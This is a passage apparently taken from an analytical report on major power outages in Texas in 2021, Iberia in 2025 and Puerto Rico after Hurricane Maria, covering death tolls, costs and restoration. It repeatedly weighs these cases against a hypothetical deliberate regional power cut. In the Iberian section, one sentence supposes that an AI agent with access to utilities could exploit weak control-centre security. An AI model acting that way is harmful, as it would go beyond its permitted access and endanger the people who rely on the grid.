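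Officials could easily miss the connection between a death and the outage. Only about a dozen of Texas's 254 counties have a medical examiner's office, and elsewhere the elected officials who decide the cause of death need no medical training. In Galveston County, 89-year-old Eula Piangenti died shortly after the power returned to her home. Her oxygen equipment had been off for about 18 hours. The medical examiner first recorded the cause as heart failure, and changed it to exposure during the storm only after a Texas Monthly journalist contacted her.

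Deaths did not jump similarly in neighboring states that had the storm but not the long outages, which suggests that cold weather alone did not kill most of these people. The comparison is imperfect because many houses farther north have better insulation. The combination of cold and power cuts was dangerous because people could not heat their homes, and some poisoned themselves with carbon monoxide by bringing grills inside or running cars in garages.

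Dividing BuzzFeed's central estimate of excess deaths by the two estimates of person-days gives about 20 to 46 excess deaths per million person-days of outage. Anderson and Bell's estimate for the August 2003 blackout in New York works out to about nine. A power cut in mild weather should be closer to the New York figure, because hypothermia caused two-thirds of the deaths Texas confirmed.

### Damage, lost output and energy bills

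Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the direct and indirect losses to the Texas economy at $80 to $130 billion, as NERC reported. Klein and Silverstein, who both used to work for the state's utility regulator, put the damage to homes and property alone at more than $100 billion. These estimates overlap, so adding them would count some losses twice. The San Antonio Current gives $195 billion in a photo caption but doesn't say who calculated it, so that figure deserves little weight.

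Property damage probably makes up most of these totals, much of it from frozen pipes that burst and flooded homes. The output method used earlier would put the loss at roughly $3 to $6.5 billion, less than a tenth of the Dallas Fed's range, based on 15 to 34 million person-days without power and about $190 of goods and services produced per Texan per day.

That method misses factories that stayed closed after their power returned. Texas has nearly three-quarters of America's capacity to make basic chemicals, and as much as 80 percent of the Texan share was offline after the storm. A second Dallas Fed analysis found that petrochemical and refining output in February was half of January's, and predicted that shortages would affect supply chains until the end of the year. A deliberate power cut to an industrial region could cause similar losses even without freezing weather.

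Energy bills don't belong in the same total as burst pipes and idle factories, because most of the money went from buyers of electricity to sellers of electricity and gas, though some buyers could not pay. Wholesale electricity cost about $50.6 billion during the storm, compared with $4.2 billion the week before, according to figures that state senator Nathan Johnson presented at the hearing S&P Global covered. Prices had reached the regulator's cap of $9,000 per MWh, at which 46,000 MW of load costs nearly $10 billion a day. Cutting power on a grid with plenty of generation would tend to lower wholesale prices, because it would remove demand.

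### Texas by the winter of 2025 to 2026

Texas Senate Bill 3, which became law in June 2021, addressed several of these failures. It required regulators to map the supply chain from gas well to power station and inspect the main sites for winter readiness. It also let them adjust which gas facilities count as critical electricity customers, though only facilities prepared to run in a weather emergency can qualify. The law also created a power outage alert system and a council where the gas and electricity industries can coordinate.

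When gas sites are protected, utilities also have fewer lines among which to rotate outages. In 2023 FERC recommended that Texas separate the gas facilities it would need first in a restart from the rest of its list of critical facilities. A group at ERCOT now works with pipeline companies to get electricity to the facilities that fuel its black-start units, and ERCOT can test those units without warning.

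The grid came through Winter Storm Fern in January 2026 without ERCOT asking data centers to run their backup generators, though one storm is limited evidence. Demand is growing quickly, mostly because of data centers. The *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance* by Texas RE, which oversees grid reliability in the state, lists 15.9 GW of new load with approved planning studies and another 51 GW under review that could connect by the end of 2028. ERCOT's highest demand so far is 85.5 GW, in August 2023.

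If those sites open before enough new power stations do, a freeze like the one in 2021 would cause a larger shortage. Senate Bill 6 should let utilities switch off many of the largest new sites before cutting off homes. Doing so would remove the demand those sites had added, but it would not replace generators that had frozen or run out of gas.

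## The Iberian blackout of April 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost their entire grids at 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025, leaving nearly 60 million people without electricity. Texas had come within minutes of losing its whole grid in 2021. The Iberian blackout happened on a mild spring day with plenty of working power stations. Spain lost 25,638 MW of load and Portugal 5,900 MW, according to Digital Substation, a trade publication. Together that is about three times the load of the 10 GW example region.

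ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, had the blackout investigated by a panel of 49 experts, led by engineers from Austria and Hungary, whose grids were not affected. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) calls it Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years and the first caused by excessively high voltage. The voltage rose partly because many power lines were carrying too little power, and deliberately cutting power to a region would also leave lines carrying too little.

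### Why the voltage was hard to control

Voltage, unlike frequency, depends mainly on reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and the equipment connected to it without doing useful work. Engineers measure it in megavars (Mvar). A surplus raises the voltage and a shortage lowers it. A high-voltage line both produces and absorbs reactive power, so what it adds to the grid is

net reactive power = B × V² − 3 × X × I²,

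where V is the voltage, I the current, and B and X are fixed properties of the line.

A typical 400-kilovolt line 100 km long produces about 60 Mvar of reactive power regardless of how much electricity people are using. When it carries 1,000 amps, or about 690 MW, it absorbs about 90 Mvar, more than it produces, which pulls the voltage down. At half that current it absorbs only a quarter as much, about 22 Mvar, and the surplus of 38 Mvar pushes the voltage up, which makes the line produce still more.

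Spain has many power lines and low demand in spring, which leaves surplus reactive power on the grid. The Spanish government's report (2025) describes the main tools for absorbing it. Grid operators can connect large coils called shunt reactors, but each is either fully on or fully off. Conventional power stations (gas, nuclear, coal and large hydro) have to adjust how much reactive power they absorb as the voltage changes. Solar and wind farms had to keep their reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output. Many of them could have responded to the voltage, but the rules neither required nor allowed it.

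Solar panels were producing 20.1 GW of the peninsula's 37.5 GW just before the collapse, according to EPRI (2025), an American electricity research institute. Fewer conventional plants were connected to control the voltage than in previous weeks. One plant in southern Spain that should have been running had broken down the afternoon before, and Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, did not replace it.

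A warning came on the evening of April 22, when a voltage surge disconnected several large industrial customers. The energy ministry asked Red Eléctrica for an explanation, which it received shortly before 11 a.m. on April 28, about an hour and a half before the blackout.

### From oscillations to collapse

At 12:03 p.m. power and voltage on the Iberian grid began to swing 0.6 times a second. The government's investigators linked this oscillation to one installation in the peninsula. A slower and more familiar kind, at 0.2 times a second, followed at 12:19. Spanish and French operators followed their agreed procedure for such oscillations, connecting more lines and reducing exports to France. This damped the oscillations, but it also spread less power over more lines, which raised the voltage.

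The voltage had also dipped during the oscillations, and operators had disconnected some shunt reactors to support it. At 12:32 only about 58 percent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. Staff had to switch the reactors by hand and did not have time to connect the rest. Red Eléctrica had ordered another power station in the south to start up, but the station needed an hour and a half.

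| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer disconnects in Granada, taking 355 MW of solar and wind generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar generation disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW of solar and wind generation disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | The frequency falls, and the peninsula loses step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:20 | The lines to Morocco open, and relays start switching off load |
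| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current line to France opens |
| 12:33:24 | The Iberian grid is dead |

The solar and wind farms had been absorbing reactive power, so each disconnection raised the voltage, which caused more of them to disconnect. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt network to run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal. Generators were required to tolerate 440 kilovolts for only an hour, so Spain's limit left very little margin. Some generators also disconnected at voltages they should have withstood.

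The voltage stayed more than 10 percent above normal for 16 seconds, according to part of the panel's full text reproduced in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal* (2026). Under Europe's system for classifying grid incidents, high voltage is a violation only after 30 seconds, so the overvoltage that brought down the Spanish and Portuguese grids did not qualify as one.

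The automatic defenses responded to the falling frequency but did not prevent the blackout. In about two seconds, relays disconnected 2,037 MW of pumps at hydroelectric storage plants and carried out all six stages of customer disconnections. According to the government's report, this may have made the overvoltage worse by taking more load off the lines.

A deliberate cut could run into the same problem, which the earlier calculation of a staged 5 GW cut did not include. Operators would have to connect reactors or switch off lines as they cut power, and they would need to know the voltage at which nearby generators disconnect. ENTSO-E's panel found that Spain lacked precise information on those settings, according to Infobae's *La CNMC abre expedientes sancionadores por posibles infracciones durante el apagón* (2026).

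*Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), by the British energy research center UKERC, rejects some commentators' claim that a lack of inertia caused the blackout. Inertia is the steadying effect of heavy spinning machines, and solar panels provide none. The timeline supports the paper's conclusion, because the frequency did not fall sharply until 12:33:19, five seconds before the collapse was complete, when the wave of disconnections was well under way. More inertia would have slowed that fall, but the high voltage would have kept disconnecting generators.

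The government also sent teams of cybersecurity specialists to the control centers of 14 companies. They found no sign of an attack, but they did find unpatched software, weak login controls, and office networks poorly separated from the systems that run equipment. An AI agent with access to utilities, like the one in the Brown study's scenario, could exploit such weaknesses.

### Who was responsible

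Red Eléctrica blames the power stations, which it says absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. It says it had planned the day assuming they would all meet their obligations. According to Nació Digital's *La CNMC obre nous expedients sancionadors a 35 empreses per l'apagada*, the electricity companies reply that Red Eléctrica knew from earlier incidents that the grid had voltage problems. Two of the companies, Endesa and Iberdrola, commissioned their own report from Rouco, Lobato and Echavarren at Comillas Pontifical University in Madrid.

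Evidence supports both positions. One power station, which the government's report does not name, had absorbed more than three times as much reactive power on April 22 as it did just before the collapse, so it could have absorbed more. The plant on duty in the south also responded differently from the others. But Red Eléctrica decided how many plants to have on duty and did not replace the broken one.

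The rules were also loose. ENTSO-E's panel found that conventional plants had to meet their reactive power target only 75 percent of the time. The rules did not specify how quickly plants had to respond, or penalize them for missing the target. The panel concluded that several factors had combined to cause the blackout, and it left questions of liability to national authorities.

In October 2025, Red Eléctrica announced in *El Expert Panel europeo confirma la secuencia de hechos* (2025) that the panel had confirmed its account. The panel had confirmed the sequence of events, but it did not publish its analysis of the causes until March 2026.

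Spain's energy and competition regulator, the CNMC, opened its first 20 cases in April 2026, about a year after the blackout. One was against Red Eléctrica and 19 concerned power stations, according to Libertad Digital's *La CNMC abre expediente a Red Electrica por infracción "muy grave"* (2026). The regulator soon added 35 more, and then another against Iberdrola. It classed three of the alleged violations as "very serious". One is in the case against Red Eléctrica, and the other two involve Iberdrola and the company that runs the Almaraz and Trillo nuclear plants, according to El Món's *Nou expedient sancionador a Iberdrola per l'apagada general del 2025*. The regulator stresses that none of the cases by itself makes a company responsible for the blackout.

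In June 2026 the possible fines totaled €558 million, according to Economía Digital's *El relevo de Cani Fernández en la CNMC deja en el aire* (2026). The first fines will be far smaller. In early December the CNMC was preparing to propose fines for minor violations, which the law caps at €600,000, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026). Some of these cases may first have been classed as serious, since El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reports that the regulator could downgrade serious cases. The CNMC expects to close about 50 cases in March 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last, according to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026).

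### Restarting Spain

The first help came from France, whose power reached a substation at Hernani in the Basque Country at 12:44 p.m., 11 minutes after the collapse, and supplied the first Spanish customers at 1:07. A second French connection, into Catalonia, followed at 1:35. Morocco energized a line to southern Spain at 1:04 and supplied about 100 MW. That line then failed, and operators had to restart the southern part of the grid when the line came back at 2:34.

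Meanwhile, black-start hydroelectric plants, which can start without outside power, were restoring separate sections of the grid, called islands, in the north and west. Operators gave priority to the nuclear plants, and all of them had outside power for their essential equipment by 2:46 p.m. The first thermal power station connected at 3:14. Spain had eight islands running by 3:30, according to Power Peak Digest.

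The government's report records how much load Red Eléctrica had restored at each stage.

| Time | Hours since the collapse | Load supplied | Share of expected demand | Supplied by France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:07 p.m. | 0.6 | 31 MW | 0.1% | 31 MW |
| 4:30 p.m. | 4 | 1,905 MW | 8% | 1,375 MW |
| 6:30 p.m. | 6 | 3,943 MW | 16% | 1,685 MW |
| 8:30 p.m. | 8 | 9,146 MW | 35% | 1,685 MW |
| 10:30 p.m. | 10 | 12,751 MW | 48% | 800 MW |
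| Midnight | 11.5 | 14,074 MW | 61% | 312 MW |
| 2:00 a.m. | 13.5 | 16,118 MW | 78% | 20 MW |
| 4:00 a.m. | 15.5 | 16,552 MW | 87% | 26 MW |
| 7:00 a.m. | 18.5 | 25,794 MW | 99.95% | 1,057 MW |

Operators restored very little load in the first four hours, which they spent mostly energizing lines and starting power stations. France was supplying 72 percent of the load they had restored. Progress sped up once they began joining the electrical islands. They connected the Duero valley to the Basque Country at 5:49 p.m. and had joined the other main islands to these two by 7:53. The number of thermal units running rose from 13 at 9:20 p.m. to 31 by 3:09 a.m.

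Between 4:30 and 8:30 p.m. the restored load grew by an average of 48 percent an hour, compared with 34 percent under the earlier rule of adding 5 percent every ten minutes. The load passed 10 GW about eight and a half hours after the collapse. That is close to the earlier estimate of eight hours for ten islands growing at once, although Spain also had power from France.

Red Eléctrica had predicted a full recovery in 6 to 10 hours, according to Mercado Negro. After 10 hours, half the load was still off. The high-voltage grid was fully energized by 4 a.m. on April 29, according to Red Eléctrica (2025), but operators did not consider the recovery complete until 2:36 p.m. that day, 26 hours after the collapse.

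#### What slowed it down

Several of the plants required to start without power from the grid could not supply power steadily and had to wait for electricity from another island. European rules require such plants to be tested at least every three years, but this is evidently not enough to guarantee that they will work. The government's report redacts most of its account of these failures, so nobody outside the inquiry can tell how many plants failed or why.

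Some distribution companies also could not operate their substations remotely, even after the power had returned, and had to send crews to switch them by hand. Poor telephone connections between crews and control rooms caused further delay. Rural areas tended to take longer to restore because they have more substations, spread farther apart, for the same amount of load.

#### Portugal

Portugal's only land border is with Spain, which was also without power, so for the first six hours Portugal had to rely on its own two black-start plants, the Castelo de Bode dam and a gas-fired plant at Tapada do Outeiro. At 6:36 p.m., after French power had crossed northern Spain, Red Eléctrica energized a line over the border to Pocinho. It connected two more lines just before 8 p.m. and larger ones from 8:47.

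Portugal nevertheless fully restored its transmission grid before Spain did, at 12:22 a.m., just under 12 hours after the collapse, partly because it had less than a quarter of Spain's load to reconnect. If a regional cut included all of a small area's neighbors, that area would, like Portugal, have to start its recovery without outside power for the first few hours.

#### Why it took hours rather than days

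Spain's biggest advantage in restoring power was probably the live grid in France. Automatic equipment had disconnected the lines across the border, so the rest of Europe kept its power and could start sending some back within minutes. Relays had also disconnected Spain's power stations before the high voltage could do much damage, and the country had more than enough generating capacity once they were running again. In 2021, Texas had no synchronized neighboring grid and too few working power stations.

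The mild weather also meant that few people in Spain or Portugal needed heating or air conditioning, so demand surged less on reconnection than it would have in January or August. The collapse came at midday, which gave crews eight hours of daylight to reach substations.

A government could choose to cut power to a region when most of these conditions held. But Spain also began its restart at once, before batteries and fuel ran down.

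### Trains, phones, shops and hospitals

Electric trains stopped mid-route, and rescuers had to get about 35,000 passengers off them, some in open country far from a road. The Madrid, Barcelona and Lisbon metros shut down, and traffic lights went out. Train service was slow to recover even where power had returned, because trains and crews were in the wrong places.

Most phones worked at first. Phone masts generally have batteries for a few hours at most, so coverage got worse during the afternoon, while people were trying to find their families and get home. Many listened to the news on car or battery-powered radios. Card terminals and cash machines stopped working, and shops that stayed open often took only cash.

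Hospitals switched to generators and postponed operations that could wait. Data centers in Spain and Portugal stayed online. Most homes still had running water, because many systems can supply it by gravity or have backup pumps, but upper floors that depended on electric pumps could lose it. A blackout of three or four days would have strained the hospitals, data centers and water systems much more.

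Some government institutions, including the Ministry of Defence and the Navy's headquarters, still had outages on April 29, according to *2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, an online encyclopedia article. The officials managing a deliberate cut would need working offices and telephones throughout.

### Deaths

At least seven people died in Spain, according to the encyclopedia article. Six died in Galicia, including three members of one family in Taboadela who died of carbon monoxide poisoning, apparently from a faulty generator in their home. The seventh died in a house fire in Madrid that injured 13 other people. Newspapers also reported the deaths of two women, one near Valencia and one outside Lisbon, whose breathing machines lost power at home.

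Such counts are likely to be much too low, as they were in New York in 2003 and Texas in 2021. As a rough check, the restoration figures imply that Spanish customers were without power for about 10 hours on average, weighted by load. For the roughly 45.5 million people in mainland Spain, that is about 19 million person-days of outage. (Portugal would add perhaps 4 million.) Seven deaths is about 0.4 per million person-days, compared with about 0.6 for New York's official count of six.

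In New York, the estimate based on excess deaths was about nine deaths per million person-days. At that rate, Spain would have had around 170 extra deaths. That excess should be detectable in the national figures, but only by a modest margin. About 1,200 people die in Spain on an ordinary day, or 2,400 over two days, and random variation rarely changes a two-day total by more than 98 (twice the square root of 2,400).

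The true number could easily be lower than 170. Spain was cooler than New York had been, and most people had their power back by the next morning, whereas parts of New York had none for 29 hours. The risk to someone on an oxygen machine probably rises steeply once the battery runs out, so outages averaging 10 hours may do less than half the harm of outages averaging 20.

### What it cost

CEOE, Spain's main employers' association, estimated the loss at €1.6 billion, or about 0.1 percent of Spain's annual output. RBC, an investment bank, put the cost at between €2.25 billion and €4.5 billion.

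The output method used earlier gives a cost of about €1.7 billion for mainland Spain, the value of what its people normally produce in 10 hours. This is very close to CEOE's estimate, but it is weak confirmation because both figures probably rest on similar assumptions. The blackout left roughly 250,000 MWh of demand unserved in Spain, so CEOE's estimate works out to €6,400 per MWh, or about $7,300 at the exchange rate of the time. That is just below the range of roughly $7,400 to $11,200 per MWh that ICF used for the 2003 blackout, and well below it after adjusting for two decades of inflation.

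Much of the lost output seems to have been recovered later. CEOE's €1.6 billion is about 0.4 percent of Spain's quarterly output, so losing all of it for good should have lowered growth in the second quarter of 2025 by about 0.4 percentage points. The statistical office first reported growth of 0.7 percent for that quarter, slightly more than in the quarter before. Nobody can know how fast the economy would have grown without the blackout. But factories can often catch up within days, and households usually delay buying things like washing machines rather than give up on them, although restaurants cannot recover the meals they were unable to serve.

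The loss per person was far smaller than in Texas, where the Dallas Fed's lowest estimate was $80 billion for a similar number of person-days without power. Nothing froze or burst in Spain, and few factories were off long enough to suffer lasting damage.

Since the blackout, Red Eléctrica has kept more conventional power stations running to control the voltage. By its own calculation, this had cost €666 million by April 2026, about 40 percent of CEOE's estimate of the cost of the blackout itself. Customers pay these costs through their bills.

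### Changes to the grid

The government's investigators found that voltage was noticeably steadier under this cautious way of running the grid, even when there was just as much solar power. The larger number of conventional plants connected did not fully explain the improvement. The investigators thought the rest might be due to solar farms changing their output more gradually and companies taking their voltage obligations more seriously.

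In its June 2025 report on the blackout, Red Eléctrica (2025) recommended a voltage-control service covering every kind of generation, including solar and wind farms. A year after the blackout, Red Eléctrica (2026) listed a new voltage-control service among the measures under way. Using solar and wind farms to help control voltage should be cheaper in the long run than keeping gas plants running for that purpose.

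ENTSO-E's panel also recommended aligning voltage limits and generators' protection settings, testing black-start plants more thoroughly, and redesigning automatic defenses to handle a rapid rise in voltage. Until grid operators make that last change, the relays on most European grids will keep responding to every emergency as if generation were short, by disconnecting customers, even when the problem is too little load.

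## Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria

Hurricane Maria wrecked much of the power grid in Puerto Rico, a US territory of 3.3 million people, on September 20, 2017. The Iberian collapse, by contrast, did little damage to the grid. Restoring Puerto Rico's power took about 11 months, making this the longest blackout in American history. A deliberate cut would leave power lines standing, so it should take far less time to reverse. But Puerto Rico offers some of the best evidence of what happens when a modern population goes without electricity for months.

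### Eleven months to restore power

For the first three months after Maria, Puerto Rico's state-owned utility, PREPA, could not say how many customers had power. Officials instead reported the load the grid was supplying as a share of the normal peak. The government first reported a customer count on December 29, when 55 percent had power, according to Fox 29's *Officials* (2017). The load figures below come from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Hurricanes Maria & Irma October 20 Event Summary* (2017) and its later reports. The customer figures from January onward come from *2017 Hurricane Season* (2019) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

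| Date | Time since Maria | Share of normal peak load | Share of customers with power |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 20, 2017 | 1 month | 18.5% | Not counted |
| December 20, 2017 | 3 months | 65.4% | Not counted (55% nine days later) |
| January 17, 2018 | 4 months | 82.9% | 63% |
| March 20, 2018 | 6 months | Not given | 93.4% |
| May 18, 2018 | 8 months | Not given | 98.9% |
| August 15, 2018 | 11 months | Not given | 100% of those who could safely receive it |

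The load figures made the recovery look faster than it was for most households. Reconnecting one factory or hospital restores as much load as reconnecting hundreds of homes. The Department of Energy also seems to have lowered its figure for normal load between December and January. Load rose by only 8 percent, from 1,687 to 1,822 MW, while the reported share of normal load rose by more than 17 percentage points. The final figure of 100 percent leaves out buildings that were too badly damaged to reconnect.

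*Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (Kishore, Marqués and colleagues, 2018), a household survey, found that households went an average of 84 days without electricity before the end of 2017. GAO's daily figures imply about 21 more days per customer in 2018. Together, these come to roughly 345 million person-days of outage, ten times the highest estimate for Texas in 2021. Daily Energy Insider's *Electricity sales rebound in Puerto Rico after most power restored* reports that electricity sales were 3.5 million MWh lower in 2017 than in 2016. That drop, most of which was unserved energy, is nearly four times ICF's figure for the whole 2003 blackout.

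### Why it took so long

Most of the work was on power lines. A month after the storm, PREPA had energized only a quarter of its transmission line segments and just over a third of its substations. By December 19, 83 percent of the substations were working, but almost half of customers still had no power because crews had to repair the local lines street by street. Many homes also needed repairs to the fitting where the wires enter the building, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Hurricanes Maria & Irma December 20 Event Summary* (2017).

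PREPA was about $9 billion in debt when the storm hit and had entered a process similar to bankruptcy that July. It had neglected maintenance for years and stopped trimming trees near its lines to save money, which made the damage worse. After the storm it hired a contractor, whose contract ended on November 30. American utilities normally lend each other crews within days of a hurricane, but PREPA did not ask mainland utilities for help until October 31, nearly six weeks after Maria.

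The federal government put the US Army Corps of Engineers in charge of its repair effort. The Corps had never led a large grid repair after a domestic disaster and had no contract ready for one. A dispute over one of its contracts delayed the work further. According to GAO's figures, the number of line workers on the island rose from about 1,800 in early November to a peak of nearly 6,000 in early February, more than four months after the storm.

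Supplies were also slow to arrive, because everything had to come by ship or plane. Two other hurricanes had hit the United States that season, so utilities were competing for poles and cable. Some of PREPA's equipment was also not standard on the mainland. Officials planning a deliberate cut could avoid much of this delay by signing repair contracts and stockpiling spare parts beforehand.

Mountains slowed the last repairs. The Army Corps expected rougher areas such as Arecibo and Caguas to wait until mid-April and late May, according to Good Morning America. In the most remote places that Kishore and colleagues surveyed, 83 percent of households had no power for the rest of 2017. *Satellite-based assessment of electricity restoration efforts in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* tracked the island's lights at night and found outages of more than 120 days in 41 percent of rural municipalities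 and 29 percent of urban ones.

The governor had aimed to restore power to 95 percent of customers by December, but PREPA did not reach that level until March 29, 2018. The grid was still fragile because crews had often patched old equipment instead of replacing it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Puerto Rico* describes. On April 18, the failure of one major line cut power to almost every customer again, according to PBS.

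### Sixty-four deaths or thousands

Puerto Rico's government at first counted 64 deaths from the hurricane. A state forensic institute had to confirm each one, which meant bringing the body to San Juan or sending an examiner to it while roads were damaged and few phones worked. Many doctors also did not know how to record that a disaster had contributed to a death, according to *Hurricane María and Public Health in Puerto Rico*.

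Kishore and colleagues did not use death certificates. In January and February 2018, interviewers visited 3,299 randomly chosen households with 9,522 members and asked who had died in 2017. The households reported 18 deaths before the hurricane and 38 in the 102 days from September 20 to the end of the year. The annual death rate after the hurricane was therefore

38 / (9,504 × 102/365) = 14.3 deaths per 1,000 people,

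where 9,504 is the number of members still alive when Maria struck. The official rate for the same months of 2016 was about 8.8. Applied to roughly 3.03 million people for 102 days, the difference gives the survey's central estimate of 4,645 excess deaths.

At the 2016 rate, these households would have had about 23 deaths, so the estimate rests on about 15 extra ones, each representing about 320 deaths across the island. Chance typically moves a count of 38 by about six, and a change of twice that size would move the estimate by nearly 4,000. This is why the 95 percent confidence interval is so wide, from 793 to 8,498. When addressing whether 4,645 people died, Kishore (2018), in *Hurricane Maria Mortality Study FAQ*, gives this interval and notes that 4,645 is in the middle of it. Journalists still misread the number as a maximum. NOTUS's *Puerto Rico Is Still Waiting on Billions in Aid*,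 from 2026, says the hurricane killed "as many as 4,645 people".

The survey also missed the deaths of people who had lived alone, since nobody was left in their homes to report them. A rough correction for this raised the estimate to 5,740, with an interval of 1,506 to 9,889.

Puerto Rico's government commissioned a separate study from George Washington University. Its researchers compared all deaths registered from September 2017 to February 2018 with the number a statistical model predicted from earlier years (George Washington University, *Statement Issued by Milken Institute School of Public Health*, 2018). They estimated 2,975 excess deaths, with an interval of 2,658 to 3,290. The interval is much narrower because they used the island's full death records instead of a sample. Santos-Burgoa, Sandberg and colleagues point out in *Differential and persistent risk of excess mortality from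 Hurricane Maria* (2018) that the method also does not depend on what doctors wrote as the cause of death.

The estimate is weakest in its population figures. According to a summary reproduced by Latino Rebels, the university's researchers estimated that the island's population fell from 3.33 million in mid-September to 3.05 million in mid-February. A smaller population should have fewer deaths, so the same number of death certificates implies a larger excess. When the researchers used census figures that left out this migration, the estimate dropped to about 1,200. The published interval accounts for chance but not for errors in the migration figures, so it makes the result look more certain than it is.

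Other researchers' estimates of the death toll fall both above and below 2,975. Santos-Lozada and Howard calculated 1,139 deaths, according to the University of Maryland. A review of the competing estimates, cited in *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria*, concluded that 3,000 to 3,500 people may have died once displacement is taken into account. The 2,975 figure leaves out evacuees who died on the mainland, where officials registered their deaths, according to the University of Toronto's *New study shows higher death toll among Puerto Ricans following Hurricane Maria*.

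The best single estimate of deaths on the island is probably about 3,000, which is well within the survey's interval. In August 2018 the governor said he would make 2,975 the official toll, but cautioned that it was an estimate (Nonprofit Quarterly, 2018). That toll is about nine deaths per million person-days of outage, similar to the rate in New York in 2003, although it includes people killed by the storm itself.

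### Deaths from the outage and deaths from the storm

Wind and floodwater probably killed only a small share of these people. Kishore and colleagues found that the death rate stayed high until the end of December. Households attributed only about a tenth of the deaths after the hurricane directly to the storm, and about a third to delayed or interrupted medical care. The researchers could not check these answers, and blocked roads and damaged clinics, as well as the lack of power, interrupted care.

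In the survey, 9.5 percent of households reported problems with breathing equipment that needed electricity, and 14.4 percent could not get medicines. Insulin is especially hard to store during a long outage because it normally keeps for only about four weeks outside a refrigerator, and less in high heat. People who depended on it needed ice, a generator or a steady supply of fresh doses.

Dialysis needs electricity and a lot of clean water. Dialysis centers ran short of generator fuel, water and working telephones, and some brought in generators and water filters from the mainland, according to *Changes in Migration and Mortality Among Patients With Kidney Failure*. A month after the storm, only nine of the island's 68 hospitals had their power restored. Households went an average of 68 days without water, partly because pumps had no power and partly because floods had damaged the system.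 Mobile phone service was out for an average of 41 days, and in the most remote areas 8.8 percent of households said they could not reach 911.

If long outages caused most of the deaths, remote areas should have had higher death rates, since they waited longest for power. Kishore and colleagues found no clear sign of this, but they could easily have missed it because they had only 38 deaths to divide among eight levels of remoteness, an average of fewer than five each. According to George Washington University's *Poor and Elderly Puerto Ricans Faced a Persistent Risk of Dying* (2018), researchers using the full death records found that the added risk of death was greatest and lasted longest in the poorest areas. Poverty affects health in many ways, so this finding does not isolate the effect of the outage either.

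*Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* examines whether Florida nursing home residents were more likely to die if their home lost power after Hurricane Irma, which struck the state the same month as Maria. In homes that lost power, deaths were about 25 percent higher within seven days of landfall and about 10 percent higher within 30 days. In one version of the analysis, the confidence interval for the seven-day increase in the odds of dying ran from 5 to 47 percent.

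These percentages suggest that the outages did more than hasten deaths that were days away, because the excess kept growing after the first week. If a group of homes normally had one death a day, a 25 percent increase over seven days would be 1.75 extra deaths, and a 10 percent increase over 30 days would be three. The homes that lost power may have had more storm damage, and nursing home residents are much frailer than the general population, so these percentages may not apply to a whole region.

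### Generators, solar panels and leaving the island

The Army Corps installed more than 2,300 emergency generators at hospitals, water plants and other public facilities, and more than 700 were still running in May 2018. Its previous record was 310, after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Many households bought their own small generators. Running one that burned four gallons of gasoline a day, at $3 a gallon, would have cost about $1,000 over 84 days, around a twentieth of a typical household's yearly income.

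Rooftop solar panels were little help without batteries, because most systems switch off when the grid fails, to protect repair crews. In the mountain town of Adjuntas, the community group Casa Pueblo had solar panels with batteries, and neighbors came there to charge phones and run medical devices.

Hundreds of thousands of people left. Those who moved out of the surveyed households and did not return had a median age of 25, compared with 50 for those who stayed or died. About 41 percent of the people who left because of the hurricane went to the mainland, and slightly more than half moved elsewhere in Puerto Rico. The survey undercounts the people who left, because interviewers could not question households in which everyone had gone.

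According to GAO, federal agencies spent about $3.9 billion on restoring electricity, including temporary repairs. That is nearly $1,200 per resident. The cost to the economy is harder to estimate. Puerto Rico's economy shrank by about 3 percent in 2017 and 4 percent in 2018, which suggests a shortfall of perhaps $10 billion over the two years, some of it from a recession that began long before the storm. The output method used earlier gives a loss of $30 billion, based on production of about $87 of goods and services per person per day. That method probably overstates losses badly once an outage lasts long enough for people to adapt. In Puerto Rico, factories and shops ran on generators, and federal aid paid for a great deal of work.

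### The grid since late 2024

Two private companies now run the system, with LUMA Energy operating the power lines and Genera PR operating most of PREPA's old power stations. On December 31, 2024, a cable failure cut power to nearly 90 percent of customers. In April 2025, the whole island lost power for almost two days, according to GAO. The federal government has made about $14 billion available to rebuild and modernize the grid, but GAO found limited progress, according to Legis1.

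In the summer of 2026, the island repeatedly failed to generate enough electricity. A shortage on the evening of July 18 left more than 136,000 customers without power, according to El Nuevo Día's *Registran apagones debido a deficiencia en la generación de energía eléctrica* (2026). LUMA's report on that month's outages described two unrelated breakdowns in close succession at the Costa Sur power station. In *Fallas tanto de LUMA Energy como Genera PR desataron racha de apagones*, Guillama Capella (2026) attributed the outages to faults at both LUMA Energy and Genera PR.

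After trouble at the Aguirre power station on July 28, the grid's frequency fell to 59.4 Hz and relays automatically disconnected customers. About 306,000 customers, a fifth of the total, were without power by 8:50 p.m., according to Primera Hora's *Sobre 300 mil abonados sin luz por apagones automáticos*. The relays helped here, unlike in Spain, because the grid was short of generation.

The government had planned to hire temporary generators, but the federal board that oversees Puerto Rico's finances demanded that it cancel the deal. As of mid-August, the governor had not said whether she would cancel it, according to Guillama Capella's *With no temporary power generation in sight* (2026). On September 24, faults around a substation near San Juan tripped generators at two power stations and left 214,765 customers without power, according to El Nuevo Día's *“Fallas y averías” en el sistema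 de LUMA* (2026). LUMA then disconnected generators at a third plant to keep the remaining lines from overloading.

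## Venezuela's nationwide blackouts of March 2019

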